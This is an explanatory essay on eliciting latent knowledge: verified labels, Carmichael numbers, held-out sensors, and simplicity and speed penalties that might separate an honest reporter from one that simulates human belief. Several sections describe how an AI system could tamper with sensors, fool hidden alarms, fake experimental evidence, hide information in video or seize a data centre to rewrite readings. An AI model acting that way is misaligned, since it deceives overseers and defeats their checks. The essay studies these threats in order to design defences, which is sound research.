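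The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. It raises a smaller number a, called the base, to the power n and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Nearly every composite (non-prime) number gives a different remainder within a few tries at random bases.

A few composites, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every base. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A Carmichael number n passes because no prime divides it twice and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. For 561, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

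The Miller-Rabin test gets more out of the same calculation. If n is prime, the only numbers from 1 to n − 1 whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1 themselves. Since 560 = 35 × 16, the test raises the base to the power 35 and then squares repeatedly. With base 2, the results are:

| Power of 2 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 |

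The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation also reveals the factors, because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561. The number 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 68 shares the factor 17.

A feature that copies a person whose only tool is the Fermat test marks "561 is prime" true. The Miller-Rabin label is "false", and the truth feature also marks the statement false if the model knows the factors of 561. At an error rate of 1 percent, this one label multiplies the odds in favour of the truth feature by 99.

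Developers would have to seek out Carmichael numbers. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes but only 7 Carmichael numbers, so 20 random numbers from that range would include one less than 2 percent of the time. Developers would also want harder items than 561, which is easy to recognize as divisible by 3 because its digits add up to 12. They can build large Carmichael numbers from known factors, because the product of 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 is a Carmichael number whenever all three are prime. With k = 6, the product is 37 × 73 × 109 = 294,409.

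These labels separate truth only from a simulated person with the weaker test. Someone who has both tests concludes that 561 is composite, and a feature that copies this person matches every Miller-Rabin label. Developers could instead base the labels on factors. Miller-Rabin with base 2 alone passes 2,047 = 23 × 89, so factor-based labels would count against a feature that copies a person who never tries another base, but not against one that copies a person who has the factors.

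For primes, the sequence ends there, because someone who has the factors of n and has confirmed that each one is prime is right about every number. The checking-human feature then matches a well-informed truth feature on primes, since both are correct. The two features still differ on the diamond, where nobody has a check that works in every case.

### Labels from better-informed people

In the vault case, a stronger test corresponds to a person who understands more. If an operator secretly sabotages the camera and labels the results, those labels are evidence against a simulated observer who overlooks the sabotage, but not against one who considers every weakness the operator could have thought of.

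A complete search of that kind may be impossible. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an observer would need an impossibly long time to recover. But the simulator only has to search about as well as the predictor, which must already have found the weakness if it forecasts the footage correctly. The sabotage that labels never cover depends on facts that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a transistor quirk that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. An operator could only stumble on it, but an AI system that understood it could exploit it deliberately.

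People could try to learn such facts first. Christiano and colleagues suppose that AI assistants speed up science until the operator knows far more than people do today. The assistants might be untrustworthy, which proposals such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling try to prevent by training AI systems only on tasks that can be split repeatedly until a person can judge each piece directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. An operator who has learned about the transistors can then exploit them and label the result, and a simulated person with today's knowledge gets that label wrong.

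A simulated person who knows everything the assisted scientists have learned gives the right answer except where the AI system uses facts that the scientists haven't learned. Some such facts may remain, because *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its predictions, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs. For example, a stronger successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than training the original system, so the scientists could run out of budget before they learn the remaining facts. They present this as a possibility and grant that someone might yet show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent learns.

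Another proposal, *imitative generalization*, uses gradient descent to improve people's understanding directly. A computer searches through possible changes to people's picture of the world, predicts how people would forecast the footage after adopting each one, and keeps the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. An operator who adopted the winning picture might learn as much as the available computing power allows. Labels from this operator would rule out the simulated person who knows only what science has found.

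The operator may be unable to give labels at all. The model of the world that forecasts best might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, or it might keep the words but change what they refer to. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar things. They could then give labels again, but a reporter that reasons as people would with the best model they can understand would fit those labels too.

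### Labels from made-up situations

The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest for new ideas drew 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested training in computer simulations, where developers know the position of every object and so, as with verified labels, don't need anyone's opinion. The organisers doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and a predictor trained only in simulations would probably do worse than one trained on the real world. If developers trained the predictor on both, the reporter might translate directly in the simulations and simulate a human elsewhere.

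Abram Demski, one of the prizewinners, proposed labels that are true by stipulation. A person takes an ordinary forecast and says, "Suppose the diamond is gone." A computer finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "gone", recalculates everything that depends on the changed part, and asks the reporter more questions. However good the footage looks, the person knows that the diamond is gone because they stipulated it. A reporter that goes by the footage alone will get some of the questions wrong.

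The reporter that survives simulates a person who knows the stipulation. It monitors one small part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates someone who has only the footage. If the part has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of the stipulation and simulates someone who knows the stipulation. Adding a short code can be a much smaller change than rearranging the predictor's whole account of events, so a search for the smallest change would choose the code. Demski's idea was one of those that won prizes because the organisers thought they overcame every counterexample listed up to then.

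### Hidden sensors

Developers could also install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never ask the model to predict their readings. People would check these *held-out sensors* before labelling what happened. If a microphone exposed five thefts that the camera missed, and someone watching only the camera was sure each time that the diamond was safe, each label would multiply the odds against a feature that copied this viewer by 99. Together, the five labels would multiply those odds by 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion.

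The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a simulator that would pass a check that uses hidden sensors. It predicts the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then predicts what a person would infer from the full set. This may take little more computation than predicting what they would conclude from one camera. The model may detect the extra sensors, or infer where they are from what it has learned about the developers' past behaviour.

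One reply is that developers can hide a sensor from the model by controlling the training data. If they collect all of the data before they install the sensor, the model seems unlikely to allow for that particular sensor. They can also remove any record of their own habits. Christiano, who wrote the counterexamples, doubts that this is enough, because the model doesn't need to know exactly which sensors exist. When it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict what the sensor would show and assume that a person sees the reading.

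Keeping information about a whole type of sensor out of the model is also difficult. A model with extensive information about human civilisation will include the fact that people can build microphones, and removing that information is likely to damage its performance. Even without it, the model might treat microphones as plausible because they fit with the physics it has learned. A simulator that allowed for any sensor people could plausibly build would therefore match the labels from hidden microphones. It could still give wrong answers about thefts that no such sensor would catch.

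The reply is stronger when developers choose among features a model already has. Training on labels from hidden sensors can lead a reporter to predict what the sensors show. Features that existed before the sensors can't have been shaped this way, so the rival survives only if the model already represents what a very thorough investigator would conclude, which it may not. But a model can acquire the rival much more easily for mathematical statements. A model that has learned that sound checkers confirm true answers can predict the verdict of a checker invented after its training, without a description of how it works.

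### Imaginary sensors

Developers could train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, instead of building more sensors. They would install random types of sensors in random places for training data, then ask the model about many sensors that nobody has built. People who saw all the predicted readings would have a better chance of noticing a theft. Their labels would rule out a simulated person who sees only the readings of real sensors.

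The new simulator copies a person who also sees the predicted readings, and those readings may be misleading. Every training example involves a sensor that exists. A model that can work out which sensors exist might treat the description of one that doesn't as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, and then make strange predictions.

Some tampering might also fool any sensor. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If someone broke an egg, the machines could imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk. More realistically, the AI system would hunt for sensors and tamper with each one it found. The correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor might then be the false reading it would have given after the tampering. The Center claims only that these failures are possible and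 doesn't estimate how likely they are.

One proposed fix is to alter the training data. Developers could record a sensor's output, let a robot arm damage the sensor, replace it with an identical one, and splice the recordings together as if the original had kept working. Training would then reward predictions of what an undamaged sensor would have shown. Christiano answered that the model could instead learn to predict the output of whatever procedure produced the data, in this case the spliced recordings.

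### Experiments after the event

After the AI system acts, people could gather more evidence by asking another AI to design an experiment, such as an X-ray that shows the vault is empty. Labels based on the result would distinguish the truth from the answers of a simulated person who has only the original readings, but not from the answers of one who also knows the result.

That person is wrong when no experiment can reveal the theft. The system may have tampered with the instruments that record the result or the equipment that runs the experiment. Tampering with equipment it also uses might not harm the system, because it may have built other tools or copies of itself, or it might hide the information it needs in the fine detail of an innocent-looking video.

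An experiment designed by an AI could also do the tampering itself and create false evidence of a theft. If it can do so in any vault, the evidence doesn't show whether this one was robbed. A possible remedy is to be suspicious only if a short series of actions can expose something wrong, on the assumption that faking evidence takes longer. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, tampering for 10N + 100 steps leaves a state that takes N steps to expose. In an untouched vault, someone could therefore fake evidence in 111 steps, by tampering for 110 and exposing it in one more. The method works after 200 steps of tampering, which take only 10 steps to expose. But 2,100 steps of tampering take 200 steps to expose, so the heavily sabotaged vault looks less suspicious than the untouched one.

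A related idea is to look for visible tampering that resembles the hidden kind. If a system replaces the camera's picture with a perfect fake, a slightly different plan might produce an obviously wrong picture, and people could then suspect the original plan. This fails if small changes to the plan stop the tampering. For example, a system could install a device that cuts its own power whenever its next 50,000 actions depart from a fixed sequence. Changing any one of those actions would prevent the tampering, so the changed plan would not produce an obviously wrong picture.

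### Using a hidden sensor as an alarm

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses held-out sensors to detect tampering, not to train a reporter. The predictor forecasts the readings of every sensor, but the planner, which searches for good plans, is scored only on the sensors that aren't held out. The planner therefore gains nothing by fooling the held-out sensors, and it won't fool them if doing so takes resources it could use elsewhere. Developers compare the forecasts for the two groups of sensors. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond but the held-out sensor will show an empty pedestal, it expects tampering.

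The alarm can miss tampering for reasons unrelated to the planner's aims. An outside thief may want to fool every sensor. A screen placed some distance from two neighbouring cameras would fool both, even if the planner only cared about one. The problem gets worse if developers hold out only a few cameras from a large grid. Sensors of a completely different type would be safer.

The main limitation of a held-out sensor is that repeated use weakens it. If developers redesign the system each time the alarm goes off, they are selecting for designs that don't set it off, including any that fool the sensor. In the discussion of the proposal, one contributor argued that a few rounds still provide evidence, though less each time, and suggested keeping several groups of sensors in reserve. Another thought the alarm should be a last line of defence that developers never expect to need.

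Developers could likewise choose a feature using verified labels from one kind of checker, then test it once with another kind that played no part in the choice. Failing the test would show that they had picked the wrong feature, but a feature that passed could still track the answers of a simulated person who has both checkers.

### Every labelling process has its own simulator

The same argument works for any source of labels. Call the source L. It may be a person, a checker, a set of sensors or a team of scientists with AI assistants. One possible feature tracks truth, and another tracks what the model expects L to say. The truth feature gains on its rival only if it matches a label that the rival misses. For this to happen, three things have to be true of the same question:

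- the model knows the answer;
- L gets the answer right;
- the model expects L to get it wrong.

The tie breaks only if the model underestimates L, which hidden sensors are meant to make it do. Overestimating L doesn't put the rival at a disadvantage, because both features then mispredict the label. If developers switch to a better source, L′, the new labels rule out the feature that tracks L but not the one that tracks L′.

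The Alignment Research Center considers a sequence of evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful than the last. Developers train a model on the first N and hope that it generalises to the truth. But the model might learn to copy a later evaluator, H(M), instead. If H(M) makes no mistakes on the training questions, copying it also fits the data. The method fails if simulating H(M) takes less computation than reporting the truth and some tampering still fools H(M).

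Developers could label each judgment with its evaluator's number, n, and include questions that the early evaluators got wrong. A model that always answered as H(M) would do badly on those questions, so it would have to learn how the answers change with n. Developers would then ask for the answer at some enormous n. But the easiest way to fit such data may be to model how the dataset was produced. A model that did this might treat a number that could never occur in the dataset as a data-entry error. Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which also uses evaluators of varying quality, depends on a similar extrapolation to an ideal evaluator.

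By this argument, labels alone can't give the truth feature an advantage unless the model underestimates their source, but that doesn't mean the rival will win. The regress could stop if the process is right about everything, as it is for primes, though in the vault this would mean that people had learned everything relevant that the predictor knows. It could also stop if the simulator becomes too slow or complex. The Alignment Research Center's worst case is a reporter that simulates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. The Center grants that such a simulator might be too slow or complex, which would matter if training penalised the reporter for complexity or computing time. But someone would have to show that the simulator needs the extra time or complexity on the training questions, because it could use a simple, fast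 shortcut there if the questions are easy.

### Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

The labels cover only a feature's answers, but developers could also examine how the model arrives at them. The predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that a diamond will be there. When it predicts that a thief will fake the picture, it forecasts the same image for a different reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano asked whether an efficient method can always tell two such mechanisms apart. If so, a program might detect tampering from the unusual way the forecast is produced, without any labeled cases of tampering.

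Christiano's hardest example involves primes. A number can pass the Fermat test because it is prime, or because it is a Carmichael number, a composite whose factors happen to make it pass. If people knew only the Fermat test and asked an AI for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, the AI might return a Carmichael number. Christiano compares passing the test to a camera that shows smiling people. The people may be happy, or someone may have tampered with the camera.

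For primes, the Miller-Rabin test solves the problem. Christiano worries that a learning process might find the Fermat test but have no way of finding the stronger one. The two calculations are similar, but there is no obvious mechanical way to turn the Fermat test into Miller-Rabin. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found tests like Miller-Rabin in the 1970s. An automatic method for extending the Fermat test would have to make the same discovery without using any facts about numbers.

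Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same output and nobody can efficiently tell which one is responsible. He gave this limited weight as evidence that no such cases exist. That claim covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields, and it is hard to look for counterexamples without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". In 2022 he roughly guessed that there was a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The Alignment Research Center still made it the main plan, because a 20 percent chance seemed worth pursuing until someone refuted the claim.

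If the claim is false, verified labels may have a more basic problem than the tie. In the bad case, the predictor forecasts the picture of the diamond correctly, but no efficient calculation on its internal state can determine whether the diamond is real. Christiano says that in some sense such a model "doesn't know". A probe would then have no truth feature for the diamond to read, and training on labels from other questions would only select among features that all fail there. Training a reporter would not help, because no reward can make gradient descent find an efficient calculation that doesn't exist. Interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, would have the same problem.

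Christiano suggests some ways to proceed even then. Developers could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job properly. AI systems could help design them, and people could reject a plan over any unexplained oddity in the records. But if a sensor reading means whatever ends up in a dataset, a system that seized the data centre could write any reading into it. A world in which only physical defences stopped the most capable systems from tampering also seems unstable to him. Another approach is to make sensors robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident, and then argue that a system that tampers on purpose must be able to recognise what it is doing. He sees that last step as the main obstacle, because a system might propose successful plans without distinguishing those that tamper from those that don't.

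## Is truth the simpler thing for a model to report?

Verified labels don't change the odds between the truth feature and the checking-human feature, so the starting odds determine which one the reporter learns. Those odds might favour truth because truth is simpler to report. Developers could build on this by adding a *regulariser* to the training, a penalty on some property of the reporter other than its mistakes, such as its size or running time. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, training would then favour the one with the smaller penalty.

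One measure of simplicity is the length in bits of a reporter's shortest full description. Suppose each extra bit halves the reporter's prior probability. A truth reporter whose description is 30 bits shorter than its rival's then starts about a billion times more probable, because 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion. As calculated earlier, it would still be ahead after four predictable checker errors. Nobody can measure the shortest description of a neural network, so developers would use stand-ins, such as stopping training early or applying *weight decay*, which pushes a network's weights towards zero.

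*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for entries to its 2022 contest, encouraged work of this kind. The organisers suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK, and that the penalty would probably have to depend on a reporter's structure as well as its answers. Their suspicion applies to verified labels, which are a form of better data.

### Three ways to compute a checking person's conclusion

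Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator with a simulated person who watches the vault. The comparison below is a reconstruction, not theirs. It extends their reasoning to a person with a checker, using the statement "the smallest prime factor of 201,971,023 ends in 3", which is true because the number is 10,093 × 20,011. A reporter could work out what the person would conclude in any of these ways:

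- *Simulated check.* It obtains the two factors, multiplies them, tests each for primality and predicts that the person will accept the result. Where no check exists, it predicts the person's unaided belief.
- *Filtered truth.* It reads whether the model takes the statement to be true, then works out whether a person could check the statement. If so, it reports the truth. If not, it discards the truth and reports the person's unaided belief.
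- *Patchwork.* It reports the model's own answers in mathematics and the person's unaided belief about everything else. It never translates what the model knows about the physical world.

The patchwork only approximates the checking-human feature, because some mathematical questions are not practical to check and some questions about the world are. But it matches every verified label on a mathematical statement whose answer the model knows.

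The length of each reporter depends on the lengths of its parts. Let M be the length of the part that reads the model's mathematical answers, and W the extra length needed to read its knowledge of the physical world. Let H be the length of the part that predicts what humans believe unaided, S the length of the switch between kinds of question, and V the length of a program that runs the check.

| Reporter | Length | Extra length compared with truth |
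|---|---|---|
| Truth | M + W | 0 |
| Simulated check | M + V + H + S | V + H + S − W |
| Filtered truth | M + W + H + S | H + S |
| Patchwork | M + H + S | H + S − W |

Filtered truth is always longer than truth because it contains a complete truth reporter plus a switch and a model of human belief. The model may already have most of what those additions need, which would make H and S small but never zero. Filtered truth also takes longer to run on every question.

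The patchwork doesn't contain a complete truth reporter, so it can be shorter than one. This happens whenever W is greater than H + S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 200 bits, H is 1,000 and S is 20, so the patchwork is 1,220 bits long. If W is 300, the truth reporter is only 500 bits long. If W is 5,000, the truth reporter is 5,200 bits long, which is 3,980 more than the patchwork.

Verified labels can't correct this, because labels on arithmetic only test the part of the reporter that reads mathematical answers. The shortest reporter that fits those labels would read mathematics and answer "true" to every question about the vault. Developers would have to add labels on easy physical questions, but a part that predicts what humans believe would fit those labels as well as a part that translates the model's knowledge.

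Verified labels on more subjects would help to some extent. If developers added weather forecasts and checked them the next day, the patchwork would need another part to read the model's forecasts, and every further subject might need its own part. The truth reporter would need these parts too, unless the model stores truth about all subjects in a form that one readout can use. In that case W is small, and the patchwork was already longer than the truth reporter before developers added the labels.

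### Statements that carry their certificate

The computation needed to simulate a check also depends on how developers write the statement. They can give the claim alone, as above, or include the certificate: "201,971,023 = 10,093 × 20,011, so its smallest prime factor ends in 3."

When the statement includes the factors, a reader only has to verify them. That takes one multiplication, plus 25 trial divisions to show that 10,093 is prime and 34 to show that 20,011 is. Finding the smaller factor by trial division takes 1,239 divisions, about 20 times as much work.

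When a statement comes with a certificate, checking it and working out whether it is true are the same calculation. Simulating a person who runs the checker adds only one step, predicting that the person will believe the result, so length and running time do little to distinguish the simulation from truth. Statements with certificates also test the model's knowledge only weakly. A reporter that can multiply and test primes, but has no access to what the model knows about factors, would match all the labels and then be undecided on every statement without a certificate.

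A bare statement doesn't include the factors, so a reporter has to get them elsewhere. A truth reporter can read them from the model's activations if the model has worked them out. A simulated check that starts from the number alone has to search for them, but one that also reads the model's factors only has to run the 60 or so steps of verification. The patchwork reads the model's answer and skips the verification. Bare statements therefore make the simulated check slower than truth, but they don't make the patchwork slower than truth.

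### Penalising length

Christiano and colleagues start with the hope that translation is simpler than simulation. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs a way to match each human concept to its representation in the predictor. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need its full model of human thinking.

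Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator depends only on the human it copies, while the translator can grow with the predictor. If the predictor models the world in terms of fundamental physics, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally the number of people in a room. They admit that this example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they think that translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

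They work out a cleaner case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change under fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. To find such an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells, while the simulator needs only the rules people use to describe how objects behave.

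An object that fits in a 3-by-3 square takes 9 bits to specify, one for each cell. An irregular object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take a million bits, but the rule "it moves diagonally" would stay the same length. So for large enough objects, the translator is longer than the simulator. The translator can also be slower, because it has to compare every cell, while people's observations become coarser as the objects grow.

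Arithmetic may favour truth, because people and the model can mean nearly the same thing by "factor". The Game of Life objects are more like the physical world, where W can be large. If W is large, a length penalty would exclude filtered truth but select the patchwork, even with perfect verified labels.

A language model also has to predict what people write, so it already models their beliefs, and a reporter may be able to reuse its model of those beliefs. This would reduce H and favour the patchwork further. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if developers prevented such reuse, a reporter that modelled people from scratch could still be simpler than an honest one.

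### Penalising time

Direct translation might be faster than simulation even when it isn't shorter. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to model a person's whole picture of the situation, while the translator may only have to look up something the predictor has already computed.

The same counterexample applies at first. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question might require reading many of them, and a small human model could be quicker. But human reasoning includes problems that would take impossibly long to solve exactly, so a simulator has to approximate the solutions as well as it can in limited time. The translator can reuse the predictor's solutions, and this advantage may grow as predictors improve.

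The advantage appears in training only if the questions are hard to answer by human reasoning. On easy questions, the simulator finishes quickly and the penalty doesn't favor the translator. Hard but checkable questions therefore seem valuable, because people can label them without being able to answer them unaided. ARC's contest rules let a counterexample assume that no human questioner can think of questions that require hard reasoning from the simulator. Under those rules, the designer of a training method might still find a trick for generating some, such as multiplying two large primes.

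Hard arithmetic questions slow down only a simulator that searches for the factors. The patchwork reads the factors from the model, so it needs no more computation to answer these questions than the truth reporter does. Developers would need hard questions about the physical world to slow the patchwork down.

An operator who secretly exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software could supply labeled examples. A simulated observer has to search for the weakness, while the translator reads it off the predictor. If the operator combined two weaknesses, the observer would have 4,950 pairs to consider, and if the operator combined three, it would have 161,700 triples, but the operator would still know the answer in every case.

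A simulator might respond with a different shortcut, reading from the predictor which software weaknesses are in use and still predicting human belief about everything else. This would be a patchwork with one more piece. Christiano and colleagues say that for the penalty to work, direct translation must be an efficient way to save time, and no other change to the simulator can save more.

A harder question helps only if the predictor has solved it and someone reasoning from the footage would need a long time to do so. Suppose developers encrypt a message, keep the key and ask whether the message begins with the letter A. The key certifies the answer, so they have a verified label. But if the encryption is good, the predictor can't read the message, so neither the truth reporter nor the simulator has a basis for an answer, and the label doesn't favour either. If the key appears in the footage,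 the person can use it too, and the simulator only has to carry out the decryption.

Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever dataset on which translation has a large enough speed advantage, and they left the search for one to future research.

### Penalising late variables

A predictor probably works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera will show. The direct translator needs only the earlier result, but the human simulator needs the predicted footage. Developers could try to favor the direct translator by penalizing the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. The penalty on its own computation discourages it from reading the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues compare this to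 attaching a reporter at every layer of a network and preferring those that branch off early.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The simulator has to wait for the end of the footage, because its answer depends on whether a person will see the rip.

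The predictor may also work out what people will believe before it works out the truth. Suppose the thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it hasn't yet worked out whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing an error on the labelled questions, the penalty favours it.

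In arithmetic, the patchwork and the truth reporter read the same answer at the same point in the computation, so the penalty doesn't distinguish them. In the vault, the penalty favors the patchwork whenever the computation determines what the human believes before it determines the facts.

The bad reporter in this counterexample is partly honest, because it looks for evidence that the diamond is safe as well as evidence that people will think so. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to separate the honest part from the rest. A person with AI assistance would learn both the translation and the shortcuts needed to score well in training, then answer real questions with the translation alone. They put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this below 50 percent. Filtered truth would be the easiest reporter to repair this way, since removing its filter leaves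 the truth, whereas removing the human part of the patchwork would leave nothing that could answer questions about the vault.

### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is tailored to one predictor. It might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, and its answers would be nonsense if those variables stood for something else. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter can work with.

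A simulator can escape by storing a description of the expected predictor and answering nonsensically whenever it finds a different one. This adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description. A simulation of physics can have an enormous number of variables and still follow a few simple laws, so a predictor can be easy to describe but hard to translate.

Even without this trick, the patchwork would do somewhat better than a pure human simulator, because its mathematical part depends on the details of the predictor. Verified labels would therefore make the patchwork look more specific to the predictor than its answers about the vault are.

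### Penalising inconsistency

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering and the reporter mentions it only where a person would notice, the reporter may be simulating the person.

Patterns in the probabilities can also be revealing. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who will take the diamond unless the security system prevents it. The system normally has a 1 percent chance of stopping the thief and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. But some plans include an innocent-looking step, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent, which the predictor has learned but people haven't.

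For plans with this step, the forecast shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who sees a safe diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Across these plans, the human simulator therefore gives each a probability of about 25 percent, but it almost never reports both together. Independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49 percent, a successful defence 1 percent and both together about 0.5 percent, which is consistent with independence. The simulator's answers lack the expected overlap because of how people draw inferences, and developers could penalise this.

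A bad reporter could learn to hide the artefact by starting from the person's beliefs, looking for suspicious correlations and adjusting its answers to cancel them. To know which way to adjust, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, and running the whole predictor many times for this would be slow. But if the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, an intermediate model of size 2N might expose enough of the errors with almost no extra computation. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give translation a large speed advantage.

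Within mathematics, the checking-human feature agrees with truth, so its answers contain no such artefacts, though inconsistencies could appear at the limits of checking. Suppose a model has correctly determined that two formulas are unsatisfiable, but only one has a proof short enough for people to check. The truth feature would give a confident answer for both formulas, but the checking-human feature would do so only for the one with the short proof. If a reporter's confidence fell just where proofs became too long to check, developers would have reason to suspect the reporter.

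Consistency could also make the honest reporter shorter. A reporter could contain a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and search for a function of the predictor's state that fits them, instead of specifying exactly which states count as a diamond. Those facts might be enough to identify diamonds, while the human simulator would still need everything that people know about them, so W would shrink but H would not. The main difficulty is that the human simulator also fits these facts, so developers would have to exclude it from the search. In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK has a solution in the worst case.

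### Two of the prizewinning ideas

The Alignment Research Center rewarded proposals from Derek Shiller, from Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and from Oam Patel to train a sequence of reporters. This might help against the patchwork if developers trained larger and larger predictors and penalized each new reporter only for its differences from the last. With the invented numbers above, W might grow to 5,000 bits in 50 steps of 100. At each step, extending the translation would take 100 bits, and switching to human belief would take 1,020. Training that compared only the next step would keep the reporter truthful, although the patchwork takes fewer bits over the whole sequence. This depends on the predictors changing gradually. If one of them represented the world in a new way and the translation needed another 2,000 bits, the reporter would switch to human belief.

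Abram Demski's idea is to use causal interventions, in which a person stipulates that the diamond is gone and a computer alters the predictor's state to match. It builds on the same intuition as the penalty on late variables. The forecast footage comes last, so altering it changes nothing else in the predictor. Altering the diamond's location changes whatever the predictor computes from it, and a direct translator's answers should change accordingly. The idea would complement verified labels because it suits the vault but not arithmetic. A person can coherently suppose that a diamond is elsewhere, but not that 10,093 is composite. As described earlier, a simulator that stores the stipulation as a short code can also pass this test.

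### How simply does a model represent truth?

A commenter on Burns's plan to find truth without labels argued that label-free methods work mostly when the model represents truth simply enough, and that training on labels with a simplicity penalty needs much the same condition. If a linear probe can read truth, answering honestly is far simpler than nearly all the bad strategies that Christiano and colleagues describe. The commenter was less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent the truth of ordinary sentences so simply. Reading out the truth has to be simpler than using the model's knowledge to produce whatever answer scores best, and the patchwork is one way to produce such answers.

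Burns expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment. He saw about a 75 to 80 percent chance that truth will be simple to read or that developers can easily make it so. The commenter also thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level.

A small calculation shows what a linear probe could and couldn't do. Suppose the model has a feature t that is 1 for every statement it takes to be true and −1 for every statement it takes to be false, whatever the subject. Let h do the same for unaided human belief, and let c be 1 if a person can check the statement and 0 if not. A linear probe computes a·c + b·t + d·h, where a, b and d are weights, and answers "true" if the total is greater than a threshold θ. To match the checking-human feature, it would have to meet these conditions:

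| Can a person check it? | t | h | Required answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | −1 | true | a + b − d > θ |
| no | −1 | 1 | true | −b + d > θ |
| yes | −1 | 1 | false | a − b + d ≤ θ |
| no | 1 | −1 | false | b − d ≤ θ |

Adding the two conditions for "true" gives a > 2θ, and adding the two for "false" gives a ≤ 2θ. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe can't build the checking-human feature from these features, although it can read truth from them. It could find the checking-human feature only if the model had already computed it.

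The protection disappears if the model has no general truth feature. Suppose it has one feature, m, that is 1 for true mathematical statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for all other statements, and another, w, that does the same for statements about the world. With a threshold of 0, the truth probe is then m + w, and the patchwork is 2m + h. On mathematical statements, 2m outweighs h, and on all others the patchwork probe equals h. This probe fits the verified labels on arithmetic and the labels on easy physical questions, and it doesn't need a switch.

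Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would then favor the probe with the smaller sum. The sum is 1² + 1² = 2 for the truth probe and 2² + 1² = 5 for the patchwork, so truth wins if the model represents w as strongly as h. If w is weaker, the truth probe needs a larger weight to read it equally clearly. At half the strength, that weight is 2 and both sums are 5. Below that, the patchwork has the smaller sum. Canavan and colleagues' concern that human beliefs may stand out more in a model than truth does would therefore matter even with perfect verified labels in mathematics.

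## Are there few enough candidates to tell them apart without labels?

Verified labels leave the truth feature tied with the checking-human feature, and a preference for simple reporters may favour either. Another approach is to list every truth-like feature in a model and pick out truth by something other than labelled answers. Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, sketched such a plan in 2022. It depends on four hypotheses:

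1. A capable model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Developers can find all of them, with something like contrast-consistent search.
3. One of them tracks whether a statement is actually true.
4. Developers can work out which one without labels.

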